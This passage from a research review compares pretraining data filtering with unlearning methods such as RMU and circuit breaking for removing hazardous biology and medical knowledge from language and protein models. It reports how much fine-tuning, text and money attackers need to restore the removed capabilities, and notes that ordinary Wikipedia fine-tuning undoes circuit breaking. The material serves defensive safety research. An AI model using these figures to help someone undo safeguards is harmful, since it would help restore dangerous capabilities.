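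Larger models with similar scores can also differ in what they reveal. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, took two models that had unlearned the same news articles with RMU and tested models along a curve between their weights. Scores on the forget and retain domains barely changed along the curve, but a measure of privacy leakage, ideally zero, swung between −100 and +100. They also conclude from the paths between models that most unlearning methods work differently from retraining without the data. Privacy leakage is not the same as relearning, so this leakage result supports the Korean result only indirectly. The Korean experiment used tiny models and a forget domain that made up half the training text, whereas hazardous biology is a small fraction of a real corpus. The experiment refutes a general rule that equal outputs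 mean equal durability, but it gives no estimate of the gap for a large model.

### Whether the overlap lies in the subject or in its storage

Standard unlearning methods do well when the forget domain is isolated, as with the invented writers of the TOFU benchmark. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they damage neighbouring knowledge in subjects with both harmful and harmless uses. One possible reason is that virology is part of what a vaccine researcher needs to know, in which case no method could remove the virology and keep everything the researcher needs. Another is that the network may happen to store separable facts together.

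The Paris example suggests that the problem lies at least partly in how the model stores facts. The English statement overlapped by only about 50% with its German and Spanish translations, and weakly with the Russian and Portuguese ones, but by 84% with an English statement about the capital of Spain. Since the translations shared its meaning but overlapped less, overlap in this model seems to depend heavily on the wording of the sentence.

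Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the question more directly by holding the subject constant and changing how models store it. They trained six models with 254 million weights each on the same Wikipedia articles, with biology as the forget domain. They confined what a model learned from biology articles to a small set of weights for a fraction of the training steps, which ranged from none to all across the six models. The larger this fraction, the less the model's activity on biology resembled its activity on other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about how it had been trained.

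They compared the damage to the retain domain when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes each token about two-thirds as probable as before. Under a form of gradient ascent and under RMU, the least entangled models had about a quarter as much damage as the most entangled one. Under a third method, which moves the weights as far as possible from their original values, the most entangled model had only 1.3 times as much damage as the least entangled ones, and the differences were within the margin of error.

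So the same subject can be much easier or harder to remove depending on how a network stores it. Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training procedure may have altered more than entanglement. The benefit also jumped between two groups of models instead of rising smoothly. Still, the study kept the data and the unlearning methods the same throughout, which earlier studies had not managed.

Developers may be able to reduce this kind of overlap even in a finished model. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes extra training that pushes the model's internal activity on forget examples away from its activity on retain examples. In the best case, this training cut a measure of entanglement by 88% without harming the retain domain. Standard unlearning worked better afterwards, and the forgotten knowledge was harder to recover.

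Part of the overlap probably lies in the subject itself. A medical article that explains an infection contains some biology, however the network stores it. Wybitul and colleagues grouped medicine, chemistry and earth science separately, as neighbours of biology. Biology separated from these only about two-thirds as much as from unrelated subjects, and they suspect this is because articles on neighbouring subjects contain unlabelled biology. Under gradient ascent, the less entangled models again lost about a quarter as much of this neighbouring knowledge as the more entangled ones, but under RMU there was no clear difference.

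A filtered model can help distinguish the two kinds of overlap. *RA²* (2026) uses the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* as reference points for harmless questions close to the forgotten subject. The two should give similar answers, so if an unlearned model's answers differ greatly from both, that suggests the unlearning itself caused damage. Any gap between the two reference models would show what neighbouring knowledge a developer loses by filtering out the text. The unlearning method that came closest to the reference models steers the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards regions it also occupies on ordinary text, rather than only pushing it away from where it was.

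## How data filtering keeps a capability from forming

An unlearning method has to separate wanted from unwanted knowledge inside the model's weights, where the two overlap. With filtering, the developer separates them in the training text, which people can read and label before a model learns from it. The two can still overlap in the text, because one article can teach both vaccine design and something more dangerous, but the developer can inspect what the filter removes.

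### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million pretraining documents to sort, so they began with a keyword filter, which takes little compute. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, searched 15,231 of the WMDP biology papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then rechecked each term for relevance to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that are common throughout biology, which left 6,178. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks.

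The rest can go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the hazard-related examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite these as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text. The classifier rejects a document if any part of it scores above a low threshold, set at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

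The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the shorter final phase of training. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Using both the list and the classifier throughout would add 0.83% to the training compute, about half of it for generating examples for the classifier.

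A filter can make two kinds of error, which precision and recall measure:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents flagged}}{\text{all documents flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents flagged}}{\text{all hazardous documents}}.$$

On a test set of scientific papers and web documents, the keyword list had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. For every 100 hazardous documents, it flagged 98, along with about 125 harmless ones.

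Both figures probably overstate how well the list works. The list had already flagged every web document in the test, so those documents can't be used to measure what it misses on the web. The 98% therefore depends on the scientific papers and their rewritten versions. Precision on web text is also much lower than 44%. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web documents and classified only 11% as hazard-related. If those are typical, almost nine in ten of the documents the strong filter removed from pretraining were harmless.

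### What the filtered models knew

The table gives scores before any attack. The first two columns of scores are for the stricter subsets of WMDP's biology questions, and guessing would get 25% on either. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each answer scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
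| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing when they could not compare the four answer options. They scored higher on multiple choice, but some of that score probably comes from skill at taking tests. The strongly filtered model scored 49% on the questions that O'Brien and colleagues had excluded because the options give away the answer.

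The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. The differences between the filters are small, and the strong filter did worse than the weak one on multiple choice. It is therefore unclear which filter is best, but all of them clearly reduced the hazardous knowledge.

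O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did little harm. They concluded that filtering too little is more common than filtering too much.

Before any retraining, circuit breaking and filtering were about equally good in these models. Applying circuit breaking to the unfiltered model harmed general abilities about as little as filtering did, which doesn't support the prediction from chemistry that removing a capability wastes more than preventing it. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score slightly more than filtering did, and the other biology score slightly less.

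*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Anthropic, using a classifier that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering removed 33% of the model's margin above guessing on a test of harmful capabilities, while the model kept its useful abilities. On the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the margin on multiple choice and all of it when each answer was scored separately. The tests and models were different, so this doesn't show whose filter was better.

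O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the hazardous subjects to the last phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and training on the false documents often raised the models' biology scores. They suspect that biology-like text, even with false facts, made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still lets unwanted fragments through. Rathi and Radford found that only 23% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

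A model can learn a capability from fragments in its training data. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them.

Rathi and Radford labelled single tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Theirs broke down the activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B into about 16,000 features. They had Claude describe each feature and kept about 600 with medical descriptions.

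A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above their average). A token next to it also counts if any medical feature is active on it at all, and this step repeats until it adds no more tokens. The step is meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is medical by itself.

Rathi and Radford trained a classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens because running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. The classifier needs less compute and combines a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left. The words on both sides of a token matter because "virus" could refer to a disease or a computer program.

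They tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. If $R$ is the set of retain tokens, the loss becomes

$$L = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. For example, if only "aspirin" is labelled as medical in the sentence "She took aspirin because her head hurt", a model trained with masking is never trained to predict "aspirin". But it still sees the word before predicting "because her head hurt", so it could still learn what aspirin is for. With removal, the model sees only that she took something. The disadvantage is that removal leaves gaps in the context of the harmless words.

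### The compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford summarise the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown. They measure a filtered model's loss on medical text, then estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute spent on the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}.$$

Suppose that unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 4.0 with 1 unit of compute, 3.5 with 10 units and 3.0 with 100. If a filtered model trained with 100 units has a medical loss of 3.5, the slowdown is 100/10, or tenfold, because an unfiltered model needs only 10 units to reach that loss.

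For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7000-fold with token removal. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model was about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights. A 7000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 22 million weights. The effect is certainly very large, but the exact figure is less certain because the smallest model in the series had 61 million weights, so the 7000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the models they trained.

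Loss tends to overstate how well token filtering works, so the exam questions and written answers are an important check. After token filtering, the largest models scored near chance on two medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers to common health questions were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, while a model trained with masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering affected written answers less.

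In models with up to 521 million weights, starting the masking 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who filtered only the later stages to save effort would therefore lose much of the benefit.

### Missed text

A filter that misses only a few hazardous documents can still let through many hazardous facts, because documents repeat one another. Suppose a filter misses 2% of the hazardous documents at random. If 200 documents state a fact, the probability that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. If only five documents state it, the probability is about 10%. One document may not be enough for the model to learn the fact, but filtering should still work better on obscure details than on widely repeated facts.

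Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping 5% of its labels would raise this to about 15%. Small increases in errors made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once there were many.

They also compared filters built from better and worse classifiers, each set to remove exactly 20% of the tokens. The better classifiers left the models worse at medicine and better at everything else. This supports the prediction from chemistry that a method that is worse at distinguishing the two domains will lose more of the retain domain for the same effect.

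A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it misses less hazardous text, though it will also flag more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn the subjects the developer wants to keep from the remaining data, but the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

Removing a large share of the training text may make a model worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studied filters that select for quality. With a fixed supply of web text, models of 330 million weights or more did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions, provided they trained for long enough. Those filters removed between about half and 98% of the text, so the result is only weak evidence about how removing 8% would affect performance.

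In other experiments, Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order, and the larger models still learned something useful from them. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, which hints that they are related. This is worrying for anyone filtering out hazards, because if large models can learn from shuffled text, they may also learn from the scraps of hazardous text that a filter leaves behind, though Mohri and colleagues didn't test that.

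As in chiral pool synthesis, the result depends on the purity of the starting material, because ordinary training, unlike a selective catalyst, has no preference and learns from whatever text remains. (Loss masking is a partial exception, since it leaves the text alone and changes what training rewards.)

The comparison explains why a filter's recall matters so much, but the proportions don't carry over to training. If 2% of the starting material is the wrong enantiomer, about 2% of the product will be too, as long as the later steps treat both forms alike. But if a filter misses 2% of the hazardous documents, a model trained on them could learn much more than 2% of the hazardous knowledge, because those documents may contain most of the facts that are repeated across the full set.

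### Larger models

Both document and token filtering produced a larger compute slowdown in Rathi and Radford's larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar trend in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data.

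In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the score was the correlation between the predicted ranking and laboratory results. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. With viral proteins filtered out of the training data, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. For other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

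Most of the average effect, however, came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. For some other families, the filter made almost no difference.

A replication on medical text had more mixed results. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with 113 million to 1 billion weights and measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions. A document filter that removed 20% of the tokens raised this loss by 1.2 to 1.4 at every model size, with no upward trend as size increased. Token filtering raised it by 2.4 in the smallest model and 3.0 in the largest, but the largest model's training data was also filtered more strictly.

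The flat result for document filtering doesn't necessarily contradict Rathi and Radford. Each further reduction in loss usually takes more compute than the last, so a constant gap in loss can correspond to a growing slowdown.

Nobody knows whether these trends continue in much larger models. Such models learn more from each example, and whether they will need more extensive filtering is an open question, according to Casper and colleagues. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend might reverse, with very capable models learning a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models than Rathi and Radford did, but all had 6.9 billion weights, so the experiments could not show a trend across sizes.

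### Damage to neighbouring biology

Medicine relies on biology, so a medical filter is likely to remove some biology too. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on text after filtering out 3% to 50% of its tokens. At the same medical loss, token filtering consistently gave a lower biology loss than document filtering. On exam questions, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and did not affect scores in other sciences or the humanities.

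Glarou and Jaggi found more damage. The table shows how much each method raised their largest models' loss on correct exam answers, compared with a model trained on all the text.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |

With either filter, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine. Token filtering had a stronger effect here but was not noticeably more selective. However, Glarou and Jaggi tested only one strength of each filter at this size, whereas Rathi and Radford compared the two at equal medical loss. A document filter strict enough to match token filtering on medicine might have done more damage to biology.

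The last row is relevant to the prediction that filtering followed by unlearning works better than filtering alone. As predicted, adding RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activity on hazardous text, increased the effect on medicine, almost quadrupling it. It also multiplied the damage to biology by about 2.6. The prediction that unlearning would damage a filtered model less than an unfiltered one remains untested here, because Glarou and Jaggi did not apply RMU to an unfiltered model.

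The damage depends partly on what the developer chooses to filter out. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics as medicine, though a biologist might want to keep all of them. By contrast, removing viral proteins barely changed how well Maiwald and colleagues' models predicted the sequences of other proteins, and the larger models became slightly better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch. The models evidently learned little from viral proteins that they needed for predictions about other proteins.

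Skills that use the same knowledge may be harder to separate by filtering. Casper and colleagues give the example of attacking and defending computer systems. It is still an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other.

### Refusals and tendencies

A developer may want a filtered model to decline questions about the missing subject instead of making up answers, as the model did about botulism. A model plausibly needs to know a subject to recognise questions about it, in which case filtering would make refusals harder to teach.

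Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

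Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Small models trained with token filtering could still separate medical from other text, but they were much worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering questions about another.

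Filtering has been less successful against unwanted tendencies, such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of the places where a model could learn them, whereas a model can put together an insult from words it learned in harmless text.

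## How much retraining undoes each method

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the missing text, whether the developer used filtering or unlearning. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how much further training each withstands and how much that training costs.

### Biology models under a long attack

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their finished models by training them on the WMDP biology papers, which had also supplied the filter's keywords. Each attack went through the papers twice, using 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. They attacked every model four times, changing all the weights in two runs and only a small set of added weights in the other two, and averaged the results. Among the earlier studies they list, the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps, and the attack that used the most text ran for 500 steps.

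For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs a model's internal activity until it gives the unwanted answers and then trains it not to. Filtering and circuit breaking had left the models with similar biology scores, so the experiment comes close to the test of equally pure products that the chemistry suggested.

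The circuit-broken models reverted first. The filtered models resisted the full attack, which used more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-broken models withstood. Earlier researchers had usually needed a few hundred steps or fewer to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

Resistance here means only that the model scored below the baseline, so 10,000 steps is the length of an attack that the filter withstood, not the point at which all the knowledge returned. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a different attack could well work better than theirs.

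Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it at most slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. Training on false biology documents seemed to slow relearning a little on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the other biology test.

### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The same team then repeated the attack with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. Many users do similar training for legitimate reasons, such as adapting a model to a company's own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

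The filtered models are the control in this experiment. They trained on the same Wikipedia articles and learned nothing from them that helped on the exam, so the circuit-broken model can't have learned its answers from the articles either. The knowledge must still have been in its weights. This is stronger evidence of suppression than the retraining tests on WMDP facts, where some of the apparent recovery could have been new learning.

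An attacker can restore the hazardous capability in a circuit-broken model without using any hazardous text, but to restore it in a model trained on filtered data, they have to find text that contains the missing knowledge.

Filtering has much less of an advantage when the target is a tendency, such as giving harmful answers, rather than a capability. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-weight models by training them further on 3,900 examples of harmful answers. Another group had built the models and had trained one of them on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to the attack than the unfiltered one.

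### Medical models

Rathi and Radford similarly compared filtering with RMU, using medicine as the forget domain. They fine-tuned each model on PubMed research articles and counted it as recovered when its loss on other PubMed articles matched that of the unfiltered model. For each model, they used the training settings that reached this point in the fewest steps, so that poorly chosen settings would not make a safeguard look stronger than it was.

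The table gives their results for models with 1.8 billion weights.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU on the unfiltered model | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering with removal | 13 |

Retraining undid RMU most easily, even though RMU had the largest effect at the start. RMU's initial loss on medical text was three times that of the model trained with token removal, but it fell steeply within a couple of steps. If higher loss corresponds to higher purity in the chemical comparison, RMU's product was the purest at the start and the first to revert.

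The initial effect of a filter is also a poor guide to how much retraining will undo it. The compute slowdown on medical text was more than 200 times as large for token removal as for document filtering, yet token removal took only about nine times as many tokens to undo (13 divided by 1.5). One likely reason is that the slowdown applies to learning from ordinary web pages, which only occasionally mention medicine. A model learns the subject much faster when an attacker trains it only on medical articles.

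Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover the hazardous capability, whichever safeguard they had. The share fell fastest for RMU, so the advantage of filtering grew with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi used the same target, PubMed loss, and report the number of tokens directly.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
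| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 |

The token filter in the last row was stricter than in the others, which may explain part of the rise.

These numbers bear on the prediction that a combination of filtering and unlearning works better than filtering alone. It does, but not by much. In the largest model, RMU had almost quadrupled the filter's effect on medical questions, yet an attacker needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens to undo the two together. Most of what RMU added was therefore easy to remove. (Suppressing medicine during pretraining, which is the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, lasted far longer.)

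### Protein models

Developers of open biological models already use filtering as a safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, and ESM3-open, a model of proteins, excluded many viral sequences. Measuring how much of the lost ability retraining restores requires an unfiltered version for comparison, so Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of their protein models at five sizes, on about 315 billion tokens each.

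They tried four filters of different widths. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of all sequences. The widest removed every viral protein and any closely related protein from other organisms, 4.8% of all sequences.

Removing all viral proteins from the training data raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest, while the loss on other proteins never changed by more than 0.008. Wider filters had more effect, but with sharply diminishing returns. At 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when pretraining ended, so longer pretraining would probably have shown a larger effect.

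To test recovery, Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had withheld, for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens. They scored most models every 500 steps, so they know only the interval in which each one caught up with its unfiltered counterpart. The table covers the models with the widest filter and the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover, those from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. The costs assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $4 an hour. The last column is calculated from the compute figures.

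| Weights | Compute to recover, in $10^{18}$ operations | Cost | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $13–15 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

The two smallest models had recovered by the first check, after retraining that cost cents. The largest needed at most 20 hours on one chip. Performance on other groups of proteins recovered sooner. For the model with 650 million weights, recovery on proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity lists took about a third as much compute as recovery on the group in the table.

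Retroviruses accounted for most of the filter's effect, so they might have distorted the estimate. To check, Maiwald and colleagues left them out of the retraining data, and performance on the other viruses recovered with about the same amount of retraining. Retraining slightly worsened the model's predictions about non-viral proteins. At 650 million weights, loss on those proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, which is more than the filter had caused but small compared with the gap of about 0.4 that retraining closed.

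Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but is not a robust safeguard by itself. They trained only one model per setting, all of one design, so the exact trend with model size is uncertain. Their finding that little retraining undoes filtering is much harder to doubt, because a better attack could only reduce the amount needed.

### Why the figures disagree

Raw token counts are hard to compare between models that trained for different lengths of time, so it helps to convert them into a share of pretraining. In the attack on the biology models, the conversion is

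$$\frac{305 \text{ million}}{550 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00055 = 0.055\%,$$

or one token of attack for every 1,800 tokens of pretraining. The same calculation for document filtering in the medical replication, whose largest model trained on about 20.6 billion tokens, gives a share roughly a hundred times smaller.

| Study | Largest model | Sign of recovery | Tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
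| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Loss on viral proteins | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Score on a biology exam | 305 million (length of the attack) | 0.055% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion weights | Loss on medical articles | 100,000 | 0.0005% |

The smallest figure, a hundred thousand tokens, is suspicious because it is only about 75,000 words, the length of a novel, which is too little to learn medicine from. The model probably learned the style of research articles instead. These models had trained on educational web pages, few of which read like research articles, so even the unfiltered model was probably poor at predicting PubMed's style. A filtered model can reach the unfiltered model's loss by learning that style, while still having learned less medicine.

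Document filtering beat circuit breaking by more than ten to one in the biology experiment, but beat RMU by only 1.5 to one on medical loss. Writing style may explain the difference. In the biology experiment, exam scores didn't depend on style, and the models had little style left to learn because they had trained on about 11 billion tokens of academic papers before the attack. If much of the retraining of both medical models went into learning style, the ratio between them would be closer to one than the ratio for medical knowledge alone.

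The measured recovery also depends on whether the unfiltered baseline gets the same extra training. In a further experiment, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned models on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, and against that version the gap had closed by only about a fifth, so much of the apparent recovery was general improvement at the task. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining the original model alongside the unlearned one, whereas the PubMed experiments compare a retrained model with a baseline that was not retrained.

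The attackers also used different data. They retrained the protein models on exactly the sequences the filter had removed, the biology models on the collection the exam was based on, and the medical models on general research articles.

Rathi and Radford found that, to recover, larger models need retraining equal to a smaller share of their pretraining, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring retraining as a share of pretraining. The medical studies gave larger models proportionally more pretraining, so the share falls even when the number of attack tokens stays the same. In the replication, the tokens needed to undo document filtering fell only from 130,000 to 100,000 as the models grew ninefold, but the share fell about twelvefold.

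The protein models all had the same amount of pretraining, so the share rises whenever the number of tokens needed does. From 150 million to 650 million weights, the tokens needed rose by a factor of 2.3 to 4. That is less than the growth in model size, so the share might not have risen if pretraining had grown in proportion to model size. From 650 million to 3 billion weights, the ranges overlap, so the trend is unclear.

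Some of the disagreement is real, though. As models grew, the number of retraining tokens stayed nearly flat in one set of experiments and rose severalfold in the other. Maiwald and colleagues explain their result by saying that larger models learn more from each step, but filtering also leaves them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and the second effect was stronger. On medical loss, the two effects may balance.

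If recovering the capability always took 0.4% of pretraining compute, it would cost $40,000 for a model that cost $10 million to pretrain. If that share keeps falling as models grow, the cost could stay trivial even for very large models.

### The cost of computing and the cost of text

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter on the biology models today would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. The four runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so a single run that changes all the weights should take close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

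A rough check gives a similar answer. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the attack needs

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (305 \times 10^6) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. At the efficiency and price assumed for the protein models, that is about 10 hours on one chip and $42. Pretraining the model once had taken more than 15,000 chip-hours.

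The estimate assumes that the model had fully recovered the capability by the end of the attack, which the experiment did not establish. This hardly matters in practice, because an attack ten times as long would still cost only about $500. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, and that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms.

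They had already answered the cost argument by saying that good text will be harder to get than computing power. They point to the more than $200,000 spent on WMDP, and suggest that a useful collection of hazardous text might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work to assemble.

The $200,000 is only a loose guide, since it also paid for exam questions that an attacker doesn't need. But text that teaches the real hazard may be much harder to find or write. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not well understood how the quality of the text affects an attack's success.

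For protein models the argument mostly fails, because the relevant sequences are largely public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data or to the models themselves. When they filtered out only some virus families, the loss rose mainly for those families, and the model did not make up for the missing data by generalising from the others. This is encouraging for data controls, because an attacker who lacks sequences from one family could not easily substitute sequences from another.

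Keeping hazardous text scarce, however, protects only a filtered model. It would do little for a model with circuit breaking, because retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo that safeguard. The strongest argument for filtering the training data of open-weight models is that it forces an attacker to get the knowledge from somewhere else, and the number of retraining steps matters less.

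### The missing comparison

All of these studies compare filtering with older unlearning methods. No published study appears to have compared a filtered model with the selective methods of 2026, such as RepSelect and Minor Component Unlearning. Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect only with other unlearning methods. RepSelect clearly outperformed RMU, so filtering's lead over RMU is weak evidence of how filtering would compare with RepSelect.

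Comparing the published numbers doesn't settle the matter either, because the attacks used different data. The attack on RepSelect in biology used 282 short texts, each up to ten times, while the attack on the filtered models used a collection of 24,453 scientific papers. The theory behind the selective methods also applies less well to long attacks like the one on the filtered models.

A fair test would take relatively little compute, because O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models. A researcher could apply RepSelect to the unfiltered model until its biology scores matched the filtered model's, then run the 10,000-step attack on both models. Repeating the attack with Wikipedia articles would show whether RepSelect, unlike circuit breaking, survives ordinary fine-tuning.

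### Relearning and racemisation

The fifth prediction compared relearning with racemisation. Racemisation happens by itself, so chemists can state the durability of a pure enantiomer as a half-life. The durability of a safeguard on a model has to be stated as how much text and computing an attacker needs to reverse it, and how much skill, because relearning takes some of each.

A racemising sample resembles an unlearned model in one respect. The sample's own molecules turn into the unwanted enantiomer, and the knowledge that returns to a circuit-broken model likewise comes largely from its own weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated text is enough to bring that knowledge back. A company could therefore undo the safeguard by accident while adapting the model to its own documents, much as a chemist can racemise a sensitive product by heating it.

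A filtered model has little hazardous knowledge to recover, apart from what the filter missed. Retraining it on hazardous text is more like adding the unwanted enantiomer back to the flask. The chemistry has no counterpart to this difference between the routes, so the prediction that switching from unlearning to filtering would not improve tamper resistance is wrong for the methods tested so far. On medical loss, however, document filtering improved it only slightly.

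Retraining can also go further than racemisation, which stops at an equal mixture of the two mirror-image forms. An attacker with good data can end up with a model that is better at the forbidden subject than one that never had a safeguard. After Maiwald and colleagues retrained a filtered 650-million-weight model on viral proteins, its accuracy at predicting which distant parts of those proteins touch was 1.87 percentage points higher than the unfiltered model's.

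## What a filtered model can still do without retraining

A user may need to paste only one relevant page into the prompt to get a single answer from a filtered model, while an attacker who retrains the model needs enough text to teach it the missing subject. The model uses the pasted text without any change to its weights. A model can also learn a capability during its original training despite the filter, either from fragments that the filter missed or by inferring it from facts that the developer chose to keep.

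### Answering from a supplied passage

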